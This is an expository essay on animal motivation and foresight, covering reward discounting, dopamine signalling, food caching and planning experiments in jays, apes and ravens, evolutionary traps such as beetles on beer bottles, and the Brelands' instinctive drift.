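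The logarithm comes from the exponential curve. With a hyperbolic curve and a *k* of 0.1 per step, the same costs and rewards give limits of 27 and 63 steps. Under this curve, a larger reward carries the animal much further, but there is still a limit.

The limit is not necessarily a fault. If the animal really has a 10% chance of losing its reward at each step, an 18-step task takes more effort than the reward is worth on average, and the animal is right to refuse it.

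### How hard will a rat work?

Hodos (1961), in *Progressive ratio as a measure of reward strength*, tested how much effort a reward could sustain. Four rats pressed a lever for a liquid reward, and each reward required a fixed number of presses more than the one before. Hodos varied the reward's concentration and volume and how deprived the rats were, and these affected the number of presses in the last run they completed. The rats worked harder for a more concentrated reward.

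Eventually the requirement becomes so large that the animal stops. In *Effects of increment size and reinforcer volume on progressive ratio performance*, Hodos and Kalman (1963) ended a session when the animal had not responded for 15 minutes, a limit they called arbitrary. The animal's *breaking point* is the number of responses in its last completed run.

These experiments support the claim that better rewards sustain more work, up to a point. They are less useful for measuring how fast the limit grows as rewards improve. The breaking point also depends on how quickly the requirement rises, and a rat has already eaten many rewards by the time it stops. If the requirement starts at ten presses and rises by ten each time, a rat with a breaking point of 100 has pressed the lever 550 times and had ten rewards. It may stop partly because it is tired or less hungry, and partly because the next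 reward is too far off.

### Dopamine on the way to a reward

In the 17-step example, the reward's pull grows as the animal gets closer. The dopamine signal in the rat's brain follows a similar course. Neuroscientists had mostly studied dopamine as brief bursts that follow an unexpected reward or a cue that predicts one. Such a burst might start an animal moving, but it doesn't easily explain why the animal keeps going.

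In *Prolonged dopamine signalling in striatum signals proximity and value of distant rewards*, Howe, Tierney and colleagues (2013) measured dopamine in the striatum of nine rats as they ran through a T-shaped maze for chocolate milk. The striatum is a region deep in the brain involved in movement and reward. Dopamine usually rose gradually from the start of the run until the rat reached the goal. This happened in 75% of sessions recorded from the lower, inner part of the striatum and 42% of those from the upper, outer part.

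The dopamine signal seemed to track distance rather than time. Slow and fast runs ended at about the same dopamine level, and when a rat paused on the way, the level held steady or dipped slightly. In a longer maze, dopamine rose more gradually and reached nearly the same peak. It was higher on the way to the larger of two rewards, and when the experimenters swapped the rewards, the difference reversed, sometimes within a few trials.

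Howe and colleagues suggest that this dopamine signal could sustain motivation during a long approach. But they recorded dopamine without altering it, so they didn't show that the signal kept the rats running. The signal had no clear relation to running speed, and before the goal it rose about as much when a rat was heading for the wrong arm. The "distant" rewards were also only a few metres away and took seconds to reach.

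*Dual credit assignment processes underlie dopamine signals in a complex spatial environment* (2023) found a similar rise as rats ran towards places where they could get a reward, in proportion to the value of each location. Part of that value spread back along paths the rats had taken, much as it does in chaining. But the rats also seemed to infer the value of other parts of the maze, which suggests they had some internal model of it.

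Animals can perform a familiar sequence of actions without a rise in dopamine, at least in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum. In *Dynamic mesolimbic dopamine signaling during action sequence learning and expectation violation*, dopamine there was no higher than usual during the sequence after prolonged training. It still rose strongly when the cue for the start of a session came unexpectedly, and it also rose during the task if the reward was larger than expected. A sustained dopamine signal may therefore matter most while an animal is still learning what a task is worth.

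### Hunger can make animals less patient

Hodos's work with rats gives some support to the idea that a hungrier animal will persist longer for food. But hunger can also make an animal less willing to wait for a better meal.

In *Starving honey bees lose self-control* (Royal Society, 2015), Mayack and Naug trained honey bees to associate one odour with a small amount of sugar solution after one second, and another with a large amount after five seconds. A control group had no delays. The researchers tested bees after 6, 18 and 24 hours without food by presenting the two odours on opposite sides of each bee's head and recording which way it turned. The hungrier the bees were, the less they preferred the large, delayed reward.

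Neither discount formula predicts this if hunger only makes all food more valuable. Doubling the value of both rewards leaves their ratio the same, so the bee should make the same choice. Hunger must also affect how much the wait counts, or how the bee chooses. *Does Hunger Contribute to Socioeconomic Gradients in Behavior?* cites an experiment in which starlings with lower energy reserves also had a stronger preference for the smaller, sooner reward.

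Bees starved for 24 hours had more dopamine in their brains than bees starved for 18. *CYP9Q1 Modulates Dopamine to Increase Sugar Responsiveness in Honeybees (Apis mellifera)* also found that starvation raised both brain dopamine and responsiveness to sugar. So a bee can want food more but be worse at waiting for a larger meal.

Taking a smaller meal sooner may be sensible for a bee close to starving, since a larger one is no use if it comes too late. Bees in a hive can normally eat from the common stores, and Mayack and Naug's explanation for their usual patience is that they seldom get hungry enough to become impatient.

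### Patience in the laboratory and in the wild

Most animals offered a choice between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one will wait only seconds or minutes for the larger. Stevens points out that the risk of losing the food is an implausible explanation, because something would have to interrupt the animals as often as four times a minute. Experiments that added interruptions for birds and people also did not increase their preference for the sooner reward, according to Stevens and Stephens.

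Stephens and Anderson (2001) proposed a different explanation. Animals in the wild seldom have to choose one of two rewards and lose the other. More often, they find a patch of food, eat some of it and then decide whether to stay or move on. A short-sighted rule can work well for that decision.

Suppose a bird takes a time *τ* to travel to a patch and a further *t*₁ to find an amount of food *B*₁ there. It can then leave, or stay for a time *t*₂ and get *B*₂ more. Over many patches, staying brings in more food per minute if

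(*B*₁ + *B*₂)/(*τ* + *t*₁ + *t*₂) > *B*₁/(*τ* + *t*₁).

Multiplying out and cancelling gives a simpler condition:

*B*₂/*t*₂ > *B*₁/(*τ* + *t*₁).

The bird only has to compare how quickly it will get its next food if it stays and if it leaves. It can ignore everything after that and still make the choice that is best in the long run.

The same short-sighted rule that works in the patch fails in the laboratory. Suppose a patch takes 60 seconds to reach and gives two pellets after 5 seconds and two more after another 20. Once the bird has eaten the first two, it can get two more in 20 seconds by staying or in 65 by leaving, so it stays. In the laboratory, the bird instead chooses at the start between two pellets after 5 seconds and four after 25, with the same 60 seconds between trials. The rule ignores those 60 seconds, so the bird chooses two pellets in 5 seconds over four in 25. It gets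 about 111 pellets an hour, when the larger option would have given it 169.

Stephens and Anderson gave blue jays both kinds of choice, matching the amounts and times. In the patch version, the jays roughly followed the long-run rate of food. In the laboratory version, they often took the smaller, sooner reward even when doing so got them less food overall.

In a follow-up, *Choice and context*, however, Stephens and McLinn (2003) found that one simple short-term rule did not explain the jays' choices in both situations. If the jays do use a single rule, it is probably a more complex one. In a second experiment, the jays did seem to treat travel time and time searching in a patch as a single delay, as the theory requires.

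Stevens and Stephens add that short delays may be easier to compare correctly. An animal can tell 3 seconds from 5 more easily than 11 from 13, so ignoring a constant eight-second gap between trials could lead to fewer mistakes.

Another possibility is that animals misjudge the time after a reward. In many experiments, choosing the small reward leads to a longer wait before the next trial, to keep all trials the same length. An animal that overlooks this extra wait will overestimate how much reward it gets over time by choosing the small one. *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* cites evidence that animals become more patient when researchers make the wait more noticeable. But it also found a similar bias in foraging tasks, where rats stay in a patch too long, so the laboratory choice task can't be the only source of the problem.

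*The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making* notes that animals' choices fit a hyperbolic curve, as foraging theory suggests, but that in most choice experiments they still get far less food than they could. This is a difficulty for the view that impatience is simply good foraging. The ecological explanation is that the animals are using a rule outside the conditions it suits. That is plausible, though the jays' results suggest nobody has yet identified the rule.

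The dispute matters for long tasks because an animal that cares only about food per minute should accept a reward three times as large if it takes up to three times as long. The longest time it will accept therefore grows in proportion to the reward, much faster than the logarithmic growth in the 17-step example. Short tests with food can't settle which pattern holds over hundreds of steps.

*Optimal Short-Sighted Rules* concludes more broadly that immediate gains may add up to the greatest long-term fitness. The patch calculation supports this for food that comes in instalments, provided that food is a good measure of success. Bateson and Kacelnik (1996) explain that most foraging models assume animals maximize their long-term rate of energy intake, which is used as a stand-in for fitness. Knowing that a rule fills an animal's stomach as fast as possible doesn't help us predict whether the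 animal will do a task that brings no food.

Differences between species fit the idea that an animal's patience is suited to how it feeds. Chimpanzees wait longer than bonobos in these tests. Stevens suggests this is because chimpanzees often hunt, which takes time before they can eat, while bonobos eat more of the plentiful vegetation around them. Both wait longer than any other species systematically tested by 2010. Capuchins, tamarins and marmosets wait about as long as pigeons and rats.

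### Why selection may favour nearer rewards

Perhaps natural selection has trouble producing patience even where it would help. Villmoare, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary origins of temporal discounting*, simulated a population of up to 500 organisms along a line that represents time. Organisms near a "peak" survive and reproduce more often, and their offspring appear nearby, so the population shifts towards a peak over generations. The population starts where a peak has just vanished, with two new peaks ahead, and has to pass over the nearer one to reach the farther one.

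A far peak twice as distant as the near one had to be about 1.5 to 2.5 times as high for the population to reach it consistently within 5,000 generations. At three or four times the distance, it had to be up to 20 times as high.

Villmoare and colleagues then made the far peak unreliable. With no uncertainty, populations could reach a peak about 4.0 times as far away as the near one. When the far peak was sometimes missing, that distance fell to 2.3 times at a medium level of uncertainty and 1.4 times at the highest. When uncertainty only reduced the peak's height, the distance was still 3.6 times at the second-highest level. The effect therefore seems to depend on the kind and amount of uncertainty, although Villmoare and colleagues conclude that any uncertainty makes a distant reward extremely unlikely to win.

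In the simulation, a population reaches the far peak through many small mutations, and the formula makes each peak's advantage fall steeply with distance. No organism waits for anything or chooses between rewards. We may therefore learn more from the results about how hard it is for selection to move from one adaptation to a better one than about why a pigeon won't wait ten seconds for food.

Villmoare and colleagues recognize that selection produces some very long sequences, such as a cicada delaying adulthood for 17 years. They argue that this is possible because development inside the body is far more predictable than weather, rivals or food supplies. A cicada nymph also doesn't have to find adulthood attractive to reach it.

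Food storing is harder to explain, because it takes effort and the reward comes months later. Stevens describes a Clark's nutcracker that pulls seeds from pine cones, carries them several kilometres in a pouch under her tongue and buries them. She may bury 33,000 in an autumn and dig them up in winter. If nutcrackers discount future food nearly as steeply as pigeons do, a winter meal could hardly motivate them in September. Stevens thinks they probably don't weigh the present and future benefits of each seed. If so, something about storing seeds must attract them at the time, unless they can foresee the winter.

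## Do any animals plan ahead, and how could one tell?

Clark's nutcrackers bury seeds in September, but this behaviour doesn't show whether they are thinking of the winter. Young birds in the crow family start storing things before they have experienced a winter. Young western scrub-jays pick up objects, carry them about and peck them into the ground, and later they hide things and immediately retrieve them. These early attempts have no obvious use except as practice. Even adult scrub-jays hide stones when they have no suitable food.

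What scrub-jays store depends partly on what they want at the time. Jays that have just eaten powdered peanuts store fewer peanuts. They seem less sensitive to when they will get the food back. In *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)*, jays stored about as much food in trays returned after 49 hours as in trays returned after one hour. If the birds were storing for a later meal, and discounted that meal as steeply as pigeons do, we might expect them to prefer the tray that came back first. They may have had no preference among the delays, or they may have been unaware of them.

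### The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis

In an example from Science News' *Bird Plans*, a cat waiting by a mouse hole is already hunting to meet a need it has now, so it doesn't count as planning for a future hunt. According to the *Bischof-Köhler hypothesis*, only humans can set aside what they want now to act for a need they don't yet feel, so anything other animals do for the future must be either inborn or prompted by a present drive. Suddendorf and Corballis similarly argued in 1997 that animals can't recall particular past events or contemplate anything beyond the immediate future. Children can't plan either until they are about four or five.

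To refute the hypothesis, an experimenter has to show that an animal is preparing for a need it doesn't have at the time. The experimenter also has to rule out two other explanations. The animal may be repeating an act that earned it rewards before, or it may have inherited the response because its ancestors regularly faced the same problem.

### Breakfast for scrub-jays

*Bird-brained jays can plan for the future* (Yong, 2008) describes an experiment that Caroline Raby and colleagues (2007) designed with these conditions in mind. Eight western scrub-jays lived in cages with three rooms in a row. Every evening they got powdered pine nuts, which they could eat but not store. They went without food overnight and then spent two hours of the morning in one of the end rooms. They always got breakfast in one of these rooms and never in the other. After three mornings in each, the birds got whole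 pine nuts one evening, which they could store in trays of sand in either end room.

*Time in mind*, a review of research on how animals perceive and remember time, describes birds that stored an average of about 16.3 nuts in a room where they had been given no breakfast and 5.4 in a room where they had. If the birds had no preference, a difference that large would turn up only about one time in fifty. According to the review, they weren't hungry when they stored the nuts. They also had no earlier chance to store food in the experiment, so they couldn't have learned from finding it again.

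But the jays might have put food in one room only because they associated it with hunger. In a second experiment, Raby and colleagues therefore provided breakfast in both rooms, always peanuts in one and dog kibble in the other. When the birds could store both foods, they tended to put each in the room that usually lacked it. The comparative psychologist Sara Shettleworth told Science News that the jays were the first animals to meet the criteria for planning "unambiguously".

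Shettleworth also suggested the main rival explanation, that jays may tend to store a food in places they don't associate with it, which would spread their supplies more evenly. Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021), in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future*, call this compensatory caching. It could help a bird with no concept of the future, because a thief that raids one kind of food would be less likely to find all of it. There is some support from wild American crows. Observers never saw them hide walnuts near the trees the nuts came from, and the crows carried the nuts as much as two kilometres before hiding them. The experiment with two breakfasts is especially open to this explanation, because the birds could expect food in both rooms and had no need to prepare for a hungry morning.

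Correia and colleagues (2007) and Cheke and Clayton (2012) tested more directly whether jays store food for future needs. A jay that has eaten its fill of one food wants less of it but still wants other foods, so the researchers could make the birds' appetites differ between storing food and recovering it. They reported that jays stored more of a food they would lack later, even when they had little desire for it at the time. But the birds had several sessions, and Amodio and colleagues point out that in later ones the jays could have been repeating whatever had turned out well the first time they recovered their food.

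Suddendorf and Corballis also disputed the scrub-jay evidence. According to *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, they argued that the birds did not prefer to store the food that would become more desirable.

Repeating a successful act can't explain Raby's results, because her birds had only one chance to store food. Compensatory caching can, but it can't explain all the later experiments. One or the other can explain every result published up to 2021, so the case for planning depends on ruling out both.

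### Two explanations with opposite predictions

Amodio and colleagues tried to separate planning from compensatory caching in Eurasian jays. Each bird visited one of three rooms a day for nine days. The room changed in a three-day cycle, while food was present every other day. For a bird that found food on the first day, the schedule worked out like this:

| Room | Days with food | Days without food | Next visit, if the pattern continues |
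|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 7 | 4 | Day 10, no food |
| B | 5 | 2 and 8 | Day 11, food |
| C | 3 and 9 | 6 | Day 12, no food |

On the afternoon of day 9, the bird could store food in all three rooms. A bird that spreads its supplies should favour room B, where it has found food least often. A bird planning for the next day should favour room A, and one planning for the next three days should favour A and C.

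The jays showed neither planning nor compensatory caching. Six birds completed this test, and one, Quito, stored nine items in one room and eight in each of the others. When Amodio and colleagues compared statistical models of the results, the model in which the room made no difference had a probability of 0.72. The best compensatory caching model had a probability of 0.16, and the best planning model 0.002. In an earlier version of the test, in which the rooms had two different foods instead of food or nothing, a model in which the room made no difference had a probability of 0.997.

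To plan correctly here, a jay has to notice a two-day cycle and a three-day cycle and combine them. Amodio and colleagues thought the version with two foods might have been too demanding, and even the simpler version is much harder than remembering which room has no breakfast. They also tested a different species from Raby's. Their results therefore don't overturn Raby's, but they don't support either explanation of her results. Raby's breakfast experiment had only eight birds and one evening of storing, so it can't settle the question on its own.

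### Apes that save tools

Jays depend on stored food, so an inherited response could always explain what they store. A tool that works only on an experimenter's apparatus avoids this problem. In *Apes save tools for future use*, Mulcahy and Call (2006) tested whether bonobos and orangutans would keep such a tool until they needed it. According to Scientific American, they first trained five apes of each species to use a tool to get fruit from the apparatus.

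In the test, an ape could see the apparatus but not reach it, and could choose from suitable and unsuitable tools. It then went to a waiting room, and the experimenters removed any tools it had left behind. An hour later it could return to the apparatus, but it could get the fruit only if it had taken a suitable tool with it and brought it back.

The apes did so about 30% of the time, according to Live Science's *In the Tool Shed, Apes Plan Ahead*. Only one of the four tools was suitable, so a random pick would be right 25% of the time, but this is a rough comparison because an ape could also take nothing. An orangutan called Dokana succeeded nearly every time. When the wait was 14 hours, she came back with the right tool in 7 of 11 trials. A third experiment, which used a hook instead, showed that apes could succeed without seeing the apparatus while they chose.

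Mulcahy and Call added a control to test whether the apes carried tools only because carrying them had led to fruit. Two new apes received fruit if they came back with the hook, but they had no task to use it for. They brought it back in only 2 of 16 trials. Mulcahy and Call reasoned that these apes should have done as well as the others if reward alone explained the carrying.

Osvath and Osvath (2008) found that chimpanzees and orangutans would pass up a small helping of a favourite food to take a tool that could get them more later. But an ape that likes fruit probably wants fruit both when it chooses the tool and when it uses it, so these experiments tested whether apes would prepare for an event hours away, not whether they would prepare for a need they didn't yet feel.

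### Ravens with stones and bottle caps

Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, gave ravens two tasks unrelated to storing food. In one, a raven had to put a stone into an apparatus to get a reward. In the other, it had to give a person a bottle cap in exchange for a reward. According to Faunalytics' *Ravens Are Better At Planning Than 4-Year-Olds*, the study used five hand-raised adults, with four in each task because one male was too scared of the apparatus.

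The ravens had at least eight training trials with the stone and 35 with the cap. They also spent five minutes with other objects that never earned them anything. In the test, they chose between the useful object and three useless ones, then waited 15 minutes before they could use their choice. They succeeded 86% of the time with the stone, according to ScienceAlert, and nearly 77% with the cap, according to RedOrbit's *Ravens show surprising ability to plan ahead*. After a 17-hour wait, they succeeded about 90% of the time with either object.

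In another test, the objects included a small piece of food, and the ravens still mostly took the stone or the cap. Kabadayi and Osvath concluded that ravens can plan for purposes other than storing food, control themselves and take account of how long they must wait for a reward. They told reporters that the birds had performed well from the first experiment, so they were not just acting out of habit.

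But the birds were trained before the first experiment, and before the 17-hour test they went through two further sets of trials in which the right choice could earn a reward. By then each bird had made 28 choices in the stone task, so practice may partly explain the high score after 17 hours.

Redshaw, Taylor and Suddendorf (2017) argued that simpler explanations based on learning were still possible. Osvath and Kabadayi replied in 2018 that ravens do plan flexibly, meaning that ravens decide about a future they can't currently perceive, in tasks for which they have no inborn predisposition. This definition is less strict than the Bischof-Köhler test because it doesn't require the animal to act for a need it doesn't currently feel, so a raven that wants the food throughout can still meet it.

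### Planning without a future

In *What can associative learning do for planning?*, Lind (2018) tested the simpler explanation by simulating the ape and raven experiments. He used the same learning model as the nut-cracking simulation, so the simulated animals relied on learned values and couldn't imagine later events or compare possible futures.

In training, value passes back from the food to the person who takes the cap, and from that person to the cap. The raven later picks the cap from among useless objects because of this learned value. The 17-hour wait makes little difference, because animals keep such values in long-term memory. Lind compares the raven to a dog that has learned to put its toys in a basket for a reward and still remembers how the next day.

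The same process can produce what looks like self-control. Suppose that picking up the cap has become worth 5 to a raven, a small piece of food is worth 2, and three useless objects are worth nothing. With Lind's exploration setting, the model chooses the cap about 93% of the time. If value couldn't pass back to the cap, picking it up would be worth roughly nothing, and the raven would take the food about 65% of the time and the cap only 9%. In Lind's own simulations, animals without conditioned reinforcement also failed to learn to choose the useful objects, and took the small reward more and more often.

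Lind ran 500 simulated animals through each procedure, using the same learning rate throughout. They reproduced several of the main results:

- Both apes and ravens chose the useful objects more often than chance.
- The ravens did better than the apes, because they had more training and had also learned that the other objects were useless.
- The apes improved over the first two experiments and did worse when the tool changed to a hook.
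- The ravens did almost perfectly when they could use the object immediately.

The simulations matched other results less well. Simulated ravens did worse with the stone than real ravens, which Lind attributes to the real birds' long experience of people, objects and experiments. When food was among the objects, the real ravens' success with the cap fell further than the simulation predicted. In Mulcahy and Call's control, the simulated apes brought the tool back more often than the real ones. Lind suggests that the real apes had trouble connecting the tool with the fruit, because more time passed between picking it up and the reward, and they never used it to get the fruit. That is possible, but the model's predictions were least accurate for this control, which was the part of the study designed to exclude learning.

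In his simulation, Lind assumed that the animals could already hold objects, move between rooms and deal with the experimenters. He ignored anything else they had learned before the study and gave every object the same starting value, so the useful ones could gain value only through training and testing. Kabadayi and Osvath didn't report exactly how much experience their ravens had with the useless objects, so Lind assumed five unrewarded encounters. They also hadn't measured how much the birds preferred the large reward to the small one, so he set the values at 6 and 2. Given these assumptions, the simulation can't show that real ravens choose as the model does. Lind concludes only that learning can't be ruled out as a complete explanation of the two studies.

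He excludes the jays because storing food probably depends on inherited specializations and his model has no changing states such as hunger. Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023), in *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*, have since built a model that includes hunger, memories of what the bird stored and when, and a rule by which rewards change where it stores and searches. Such a rule could explain why jays repeat a choice that was rewarded. To explain Raby's birds, a model would also need to produce the right choice on the first evening, before the birds had recovered any food.

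### Is learned value enough?

Dufour and Sterck (2008) trained chimpanzees at length to trade an object for food, but the animals didn't save the object for a trade an hour later. Suddendorf and Corballis took this as evidence that great apes have surprisingly little foresight. The result is also a problem for Lind's explanation, which relies on learned value alone, because so much training should have made the object attractive enough to take.

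Osvath and Persson (2013), in *Great apes can defer exchange*, repeated part of the study with two chimpanzees and two orangutans at a Swedish zoo. The apes learned within 5 to 14 trials to trade a metal strip for a fifth of a banana. In the first experiment, someone offered them a tray with the strip and three other objects and let them take one. Fifteen minutes later, a different person in another place held up some banana and asked for the strip.

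Manda, a chimpanzee, chose the strip in 9 of 13 trials and traded it every time. Naong, a male orangutan, chose it in 12 of 13 and traded it in 11. Dunja, a female orangutan, chose it in 11 of 14 but never traded it, because she always went to join the male, who took it from her. The fourth ape, Maria-Magdalena, refused to take part.

In a second experiment, the apes could take as many objects as they liked from a room with no people in it. Manda brought out the strip in all 12 trials but traded it in only six. Naong entered the room in eight trials, brought the strip out in seven and traded it each time. Maria-Magdalena brought it out in seven of 12 trials, not clearly more often than chance, and also traded it each time. Dunja would not enter the room.

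Osvath and Persson therefore showed that apes can make a delayed trade, so the earlier failure is no longer good evidence of poor foresight. They admit their results don't show how the apes did it. An ape might take the strip because of its learned value, and hand it over later because someone asks for it, without connecting the two. Manda's and Dunja's untraded strips would fit this explanation, though Dunja may have preferred the male's company to a piece of banana.

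They also argue that value alone can't be the whole explanation, since Dufour and Sterck's chimpanzees had even more training and failed. They suggest that apes may also need to learn that people are reliable trading partners. The apes at the Swedish zoo had plenty of chances to learn this, because keepers routinely traded them food for objects they had picked up. That would still be learning from past rewards, but about more than the value of a single object.

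### A new need or a new route

An animal that plans and an animal with suitable learned values will both pick up the bottle cap. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change something the animal can know about but hasn't yet experienced as a result of picking up the cap.

Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet, and gave them another kind when they weren't pressing. With the lever out of reach, they gave the rats an aversion to one of the two kinds. When the rats could press the lever again, it produced no pellets, so they couldn't learn by pressing that it led to food they now disliked. Rats that had come to dislike the pellets the lever used to produce pressed it least.

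Lind's model wouldn't predict this, because in it the value of pressing changes only when the animal presses and experiences what follows. The rats seem to have known which pellets the lever produced and used that knowledge when their tastes changed. Scrub-jays passed a similar test. After eating one kind of food, they searched more where they had hidden another kind, even though experimenters had secretly emptied the trays.

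By this test, rats and jays do plan, but the result they plan for would follow almost at once and satisfy an appetite they already have. Some animals may also be able to work out short new routes, since rats in mazes seem to infer the value of places from more than the paths they have just taken.

The ape and raven experiments extended the wait to hours, but the animals still wanted the food, and the objects still worked much as they had in training. The longer wait doesn't rule out learned value as an explanation, because the value an animal has learned to place on an object can last that long. A better test would change what the animal will need later. Suppose a raven learns that a cap can be exchanged for food and a ring for water, and learns separately that a night in a certain room will leave it thirsty by morning. If it chose the ring the first time it was given the choice before a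 night there, while it still had plenty to drink, the ring's past value would be a poor explanation. Lind recommends testing without rewards, so that the animals can't learn the right answer during the test.

Of the studies here, Raby's breakfast experiment comes closest to this, because the birds were preparing for a hunger they reportedly didn't feel and had never stored food in those rooms. It remains the best evidence that a nonhuman animal can plan for the next day, but compensatory caching could still explain the result.

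An animal may not have to foresee anything when its need and the way to meet it stay the same. Nutcrackers face much the same food shortage every winter, and buried seeds relieve it in much the same way. A nutcracker that buries seeds only because it finds burying them attractive could have as much to eat in January as one that foresaw the shortage in September.

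## When do immediate rewards lead behaviour away from the goal they served?

A nutcracker's liking for burying seeds serves her only as long as buried seeds stay edible. If warmer, wetter autumns made them rot, she might still like burying them just as much. Immediate rewards helped her ancestors by making up for things they couldn't know or tended to misjudge, but a reward can stay the same when the conditions that made it useful change.

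Behaviour can also fail to reach its goal for reasons other than changed surroundings. Another inborn behaviour can interrupt the one that leads to the goal, or an animal may keep repeating a step because it notices no sign that the step is already done.

### Beetles on beer bottles

Male jewel beetles of the species *Julodimorpha bakewelli* fly a metre or two above the ground in dry parts of Australia, looking for the large, flightless females. According to Australian Geographic's *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle*, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz saw males trying to mate with discarded beer bottles at Dongara, in Western Australia, in September 1981.

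The researchers followed this up by laying four of the short brown bottles side by side on open ground, according to KUNC's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013). Within half an hour two of the bottles had attracted beetles, and six males mounted bottles in all. None left until the researchers moved them. One male they found stayed on his bottle while ants bit his genitals.

*Beetles on the Bottle* (Gwynne and Rentz, 1983) suggests that the male beetles responded to the colour of the glass and to light reflected from the small bumps on it. This is likely, but laying out four similar bottles can't show whether colour or texture matters more.

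The mistake is much more harmful because the males don't leave. Suppose one in twenty of the attractive objects a male finds is a bottle. If he wasted only one attempt on each bottle, he would lose 5% of his attempts. If he stays on the first bottle until he dies, he will find an average of 19 females before it and none afterwards. If half the objects are bottles, that average falls to one.

Biologists call this an *evolutionary trap*: the environment has changed, and a cue that once led to good choices now leads to bad ones. *Ecological and evolutionary traps* (Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman, 2002) used the term for any decision that depends on such a cue, and "ecological trap" for the narrower case of choosing where to live.

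Robertson, Rehage and Sih (2013) developed the theory further in *Ecological novelty and the emergence of evolutionary traps*. In a caption reproduced in ideonexus' *Bird Feeders, Pornography, and Other Evolutionary Traps*, they describe the bottle's colour and reflection as "supernormal", meaning stronger than a real female's. An animal that prefers stronger cues may then choose the false object over the real one. In the most severe traps, animals prefer the option that most harms their fitness (Robertson and Blumstein, 2019).

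People can exploit this. Robertson and colleagues (2017) reviewed traps that people set for pests and invasive species, and found them effective and highly specific to the target. One way to improve such a trap is to strengthen the animal's preference for it.

A trap doesn't always wipe out a population, but Schlaepfer and colleagues argue that it can if numbers fall below a critical level before the animals adapt. In the model from *How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps*, spoiling habitat that animals already use is more likely to cause extinction than adding attractive new habitat that is bad for them. This may be because adding bad habitat leaves the good habitat in place for animals that still choose it. The model also suggests that rapid evolution could save many populations.

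### Why animals don't learn their way out

A beetle could learn to avoid bottles if it noticed that mating with them produces no young. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* (2019) explains why such learning often fails. The animal has to perceive the cue, respond to it, experience the outcome and then change its behaviour, and it stays in the trap if any of these steps fails.

Animals can't learn to avoid some traps because the first mistake kills them, and others because the outcome comes too late or happens somewhere else. A female frog often leaves the pond after laying her eggs, so if a warmer climate dries the pond early and kills the tadpoles, she can't learn that she should have chosen a deeper one. Animals are similarly unable to observe conception.

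Animals can also learn to pursue a reward that no longer serves its original goal. Gannets and other seabirds learn to follow fishing boats, which throw unwanted fish overboard. The fish are an easy meal, but they are poorer food and unsuitable for chicks. More practice only makes a gannet better at finding boats. To stop following them, it would have to learn to avoid something that rewards it every time.

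Animals can make the opposite mistake and avoid something good because it lacks the right cues or resembles a danger. Some ignore restored habitat that would suit them well. This mistake is harder to correct by experience, because an animal that never enters a place can't discover that it is safe.

Some species avoid evolutionary traps by responding well to a novelty at once, especially if it resembles something their ancestors knew. Others can learn to escape, as some primates have by learning to disarm snares. But the ability to learn doesn't reliably predict which animals will escape. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* gives the example of humans, who are very good learners but are still trapped by their attraction to sugar and fat.

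### The raccoon and the pigs

The raccoon that wouldn't let go of its token had a different problem. Its surroundings contained no false cues, because putting the token in the container did earn food.

*The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes an attempt to train a raccoon to put coins in a metal box. The Brelands had by then trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. They first rewarded the raccoon with food for picking up a coin, then for dropping it into the box. It rubbed the coin against the inside of the box, pulled it out again and clutched it for several seconds before letting go. When they required two coins, it spent up to several minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing never earned food, yet it got worse, and they abandoned the planned display.

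Their pigs did something similar. A pig had to carry large wooden coins several feet to a piggy bank, usually four or five for each reward. At first the pig worked quickly and neatly. Over the following weeks or months, pig after pig began to repeatedly drop the coin on the way, root at it and toss it in the air. Eventually a pig took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and it no longer earned enough food in a day.

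The Brelands thought the pigs might not be hungry enough, so they made them much hungrier, but the rooting grew stronger. This is some of the most direct evidence against the idea that a strong enough drive will keep behaviour on course, because the pigs badly wanted the food and had already learned what they had to do to get it.

The Brelands explained these failures by *instinctive drift*, the tendency of trained behaviour to give way to an animal's inborn ways of getting food. Pigs root for food, and raccoons can strip the shell from a crayfish by rubbing and washing it. The Brelands also trained chickens to peck plastic capsules off a slide. The chickens learned this with capsules that lay still, but when the capsules began to roll down the slide, about 20% of the chickens started seizing them, dragging them into the cage and pounding them on the floor, as chickens do with insects or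 seed pods. Some dragged in more than half the capsules. Movement seems to have set off the inborn behaviour, because the chickens almost never did this before the capsules moved.

The choice rule from the fruit-eating bird shows how extra hunger could make instinctive drift worse. Suppose a pig values carrying a coin at 40 and rooting at it at 50. With *β* at 0.05, it roots 62% of the time. If hunger doubles both values, it roots 73% of the time, because doubling adds more to the value that was already higher. These numbers are invented, and the Brelands didn't measure anything this precisely. They picked examples from a large number of failures and gave few counts, so their article doesn't show how common instinctive drift is.

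The Brelands called the failures "a clear and utter failure of conditioning theory". That goes too far, since Enquist and colleagues could reproduce the raccoon's behaviour by adding an inborn tendency to a learning model. The evidence is much more damaging to another idea the Brelands attacked, that an animal can learn any response to any stimulus about equally well. In CattleDog Publishing's *Marian Breland Bailey Interprets Misbehavior of Organisms*, Marian Breland recalls that critics thought the Brelands were abandoning the study of learned behaviour. Skinner at first thought so too.

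### Fabre's digger wasp

A female digger wasp paralyses a cricket and drags it to her burrow as food for her young. She leaves it at the entrance, goes inside, comes back up and pulls it in. In 1879 the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre reported moving the cricket a few inches while the wasp was below. She dragged it back to the entrance and went down again without it. He did this forty times with one wasp, and she never pulled the cricket straight in.

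The story became a standard illustration of mindless behaviour. *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces how it spread. A popular biology book of 1931 told it together with a contrary result. In 1963 the engineer Dean Wooldridge retold it without the contrary result or Fabre's name. Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett then quoted Wooldridge's version, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish", from the wasp's Latin name, for behaviour that seems intelligent but is mechanical.

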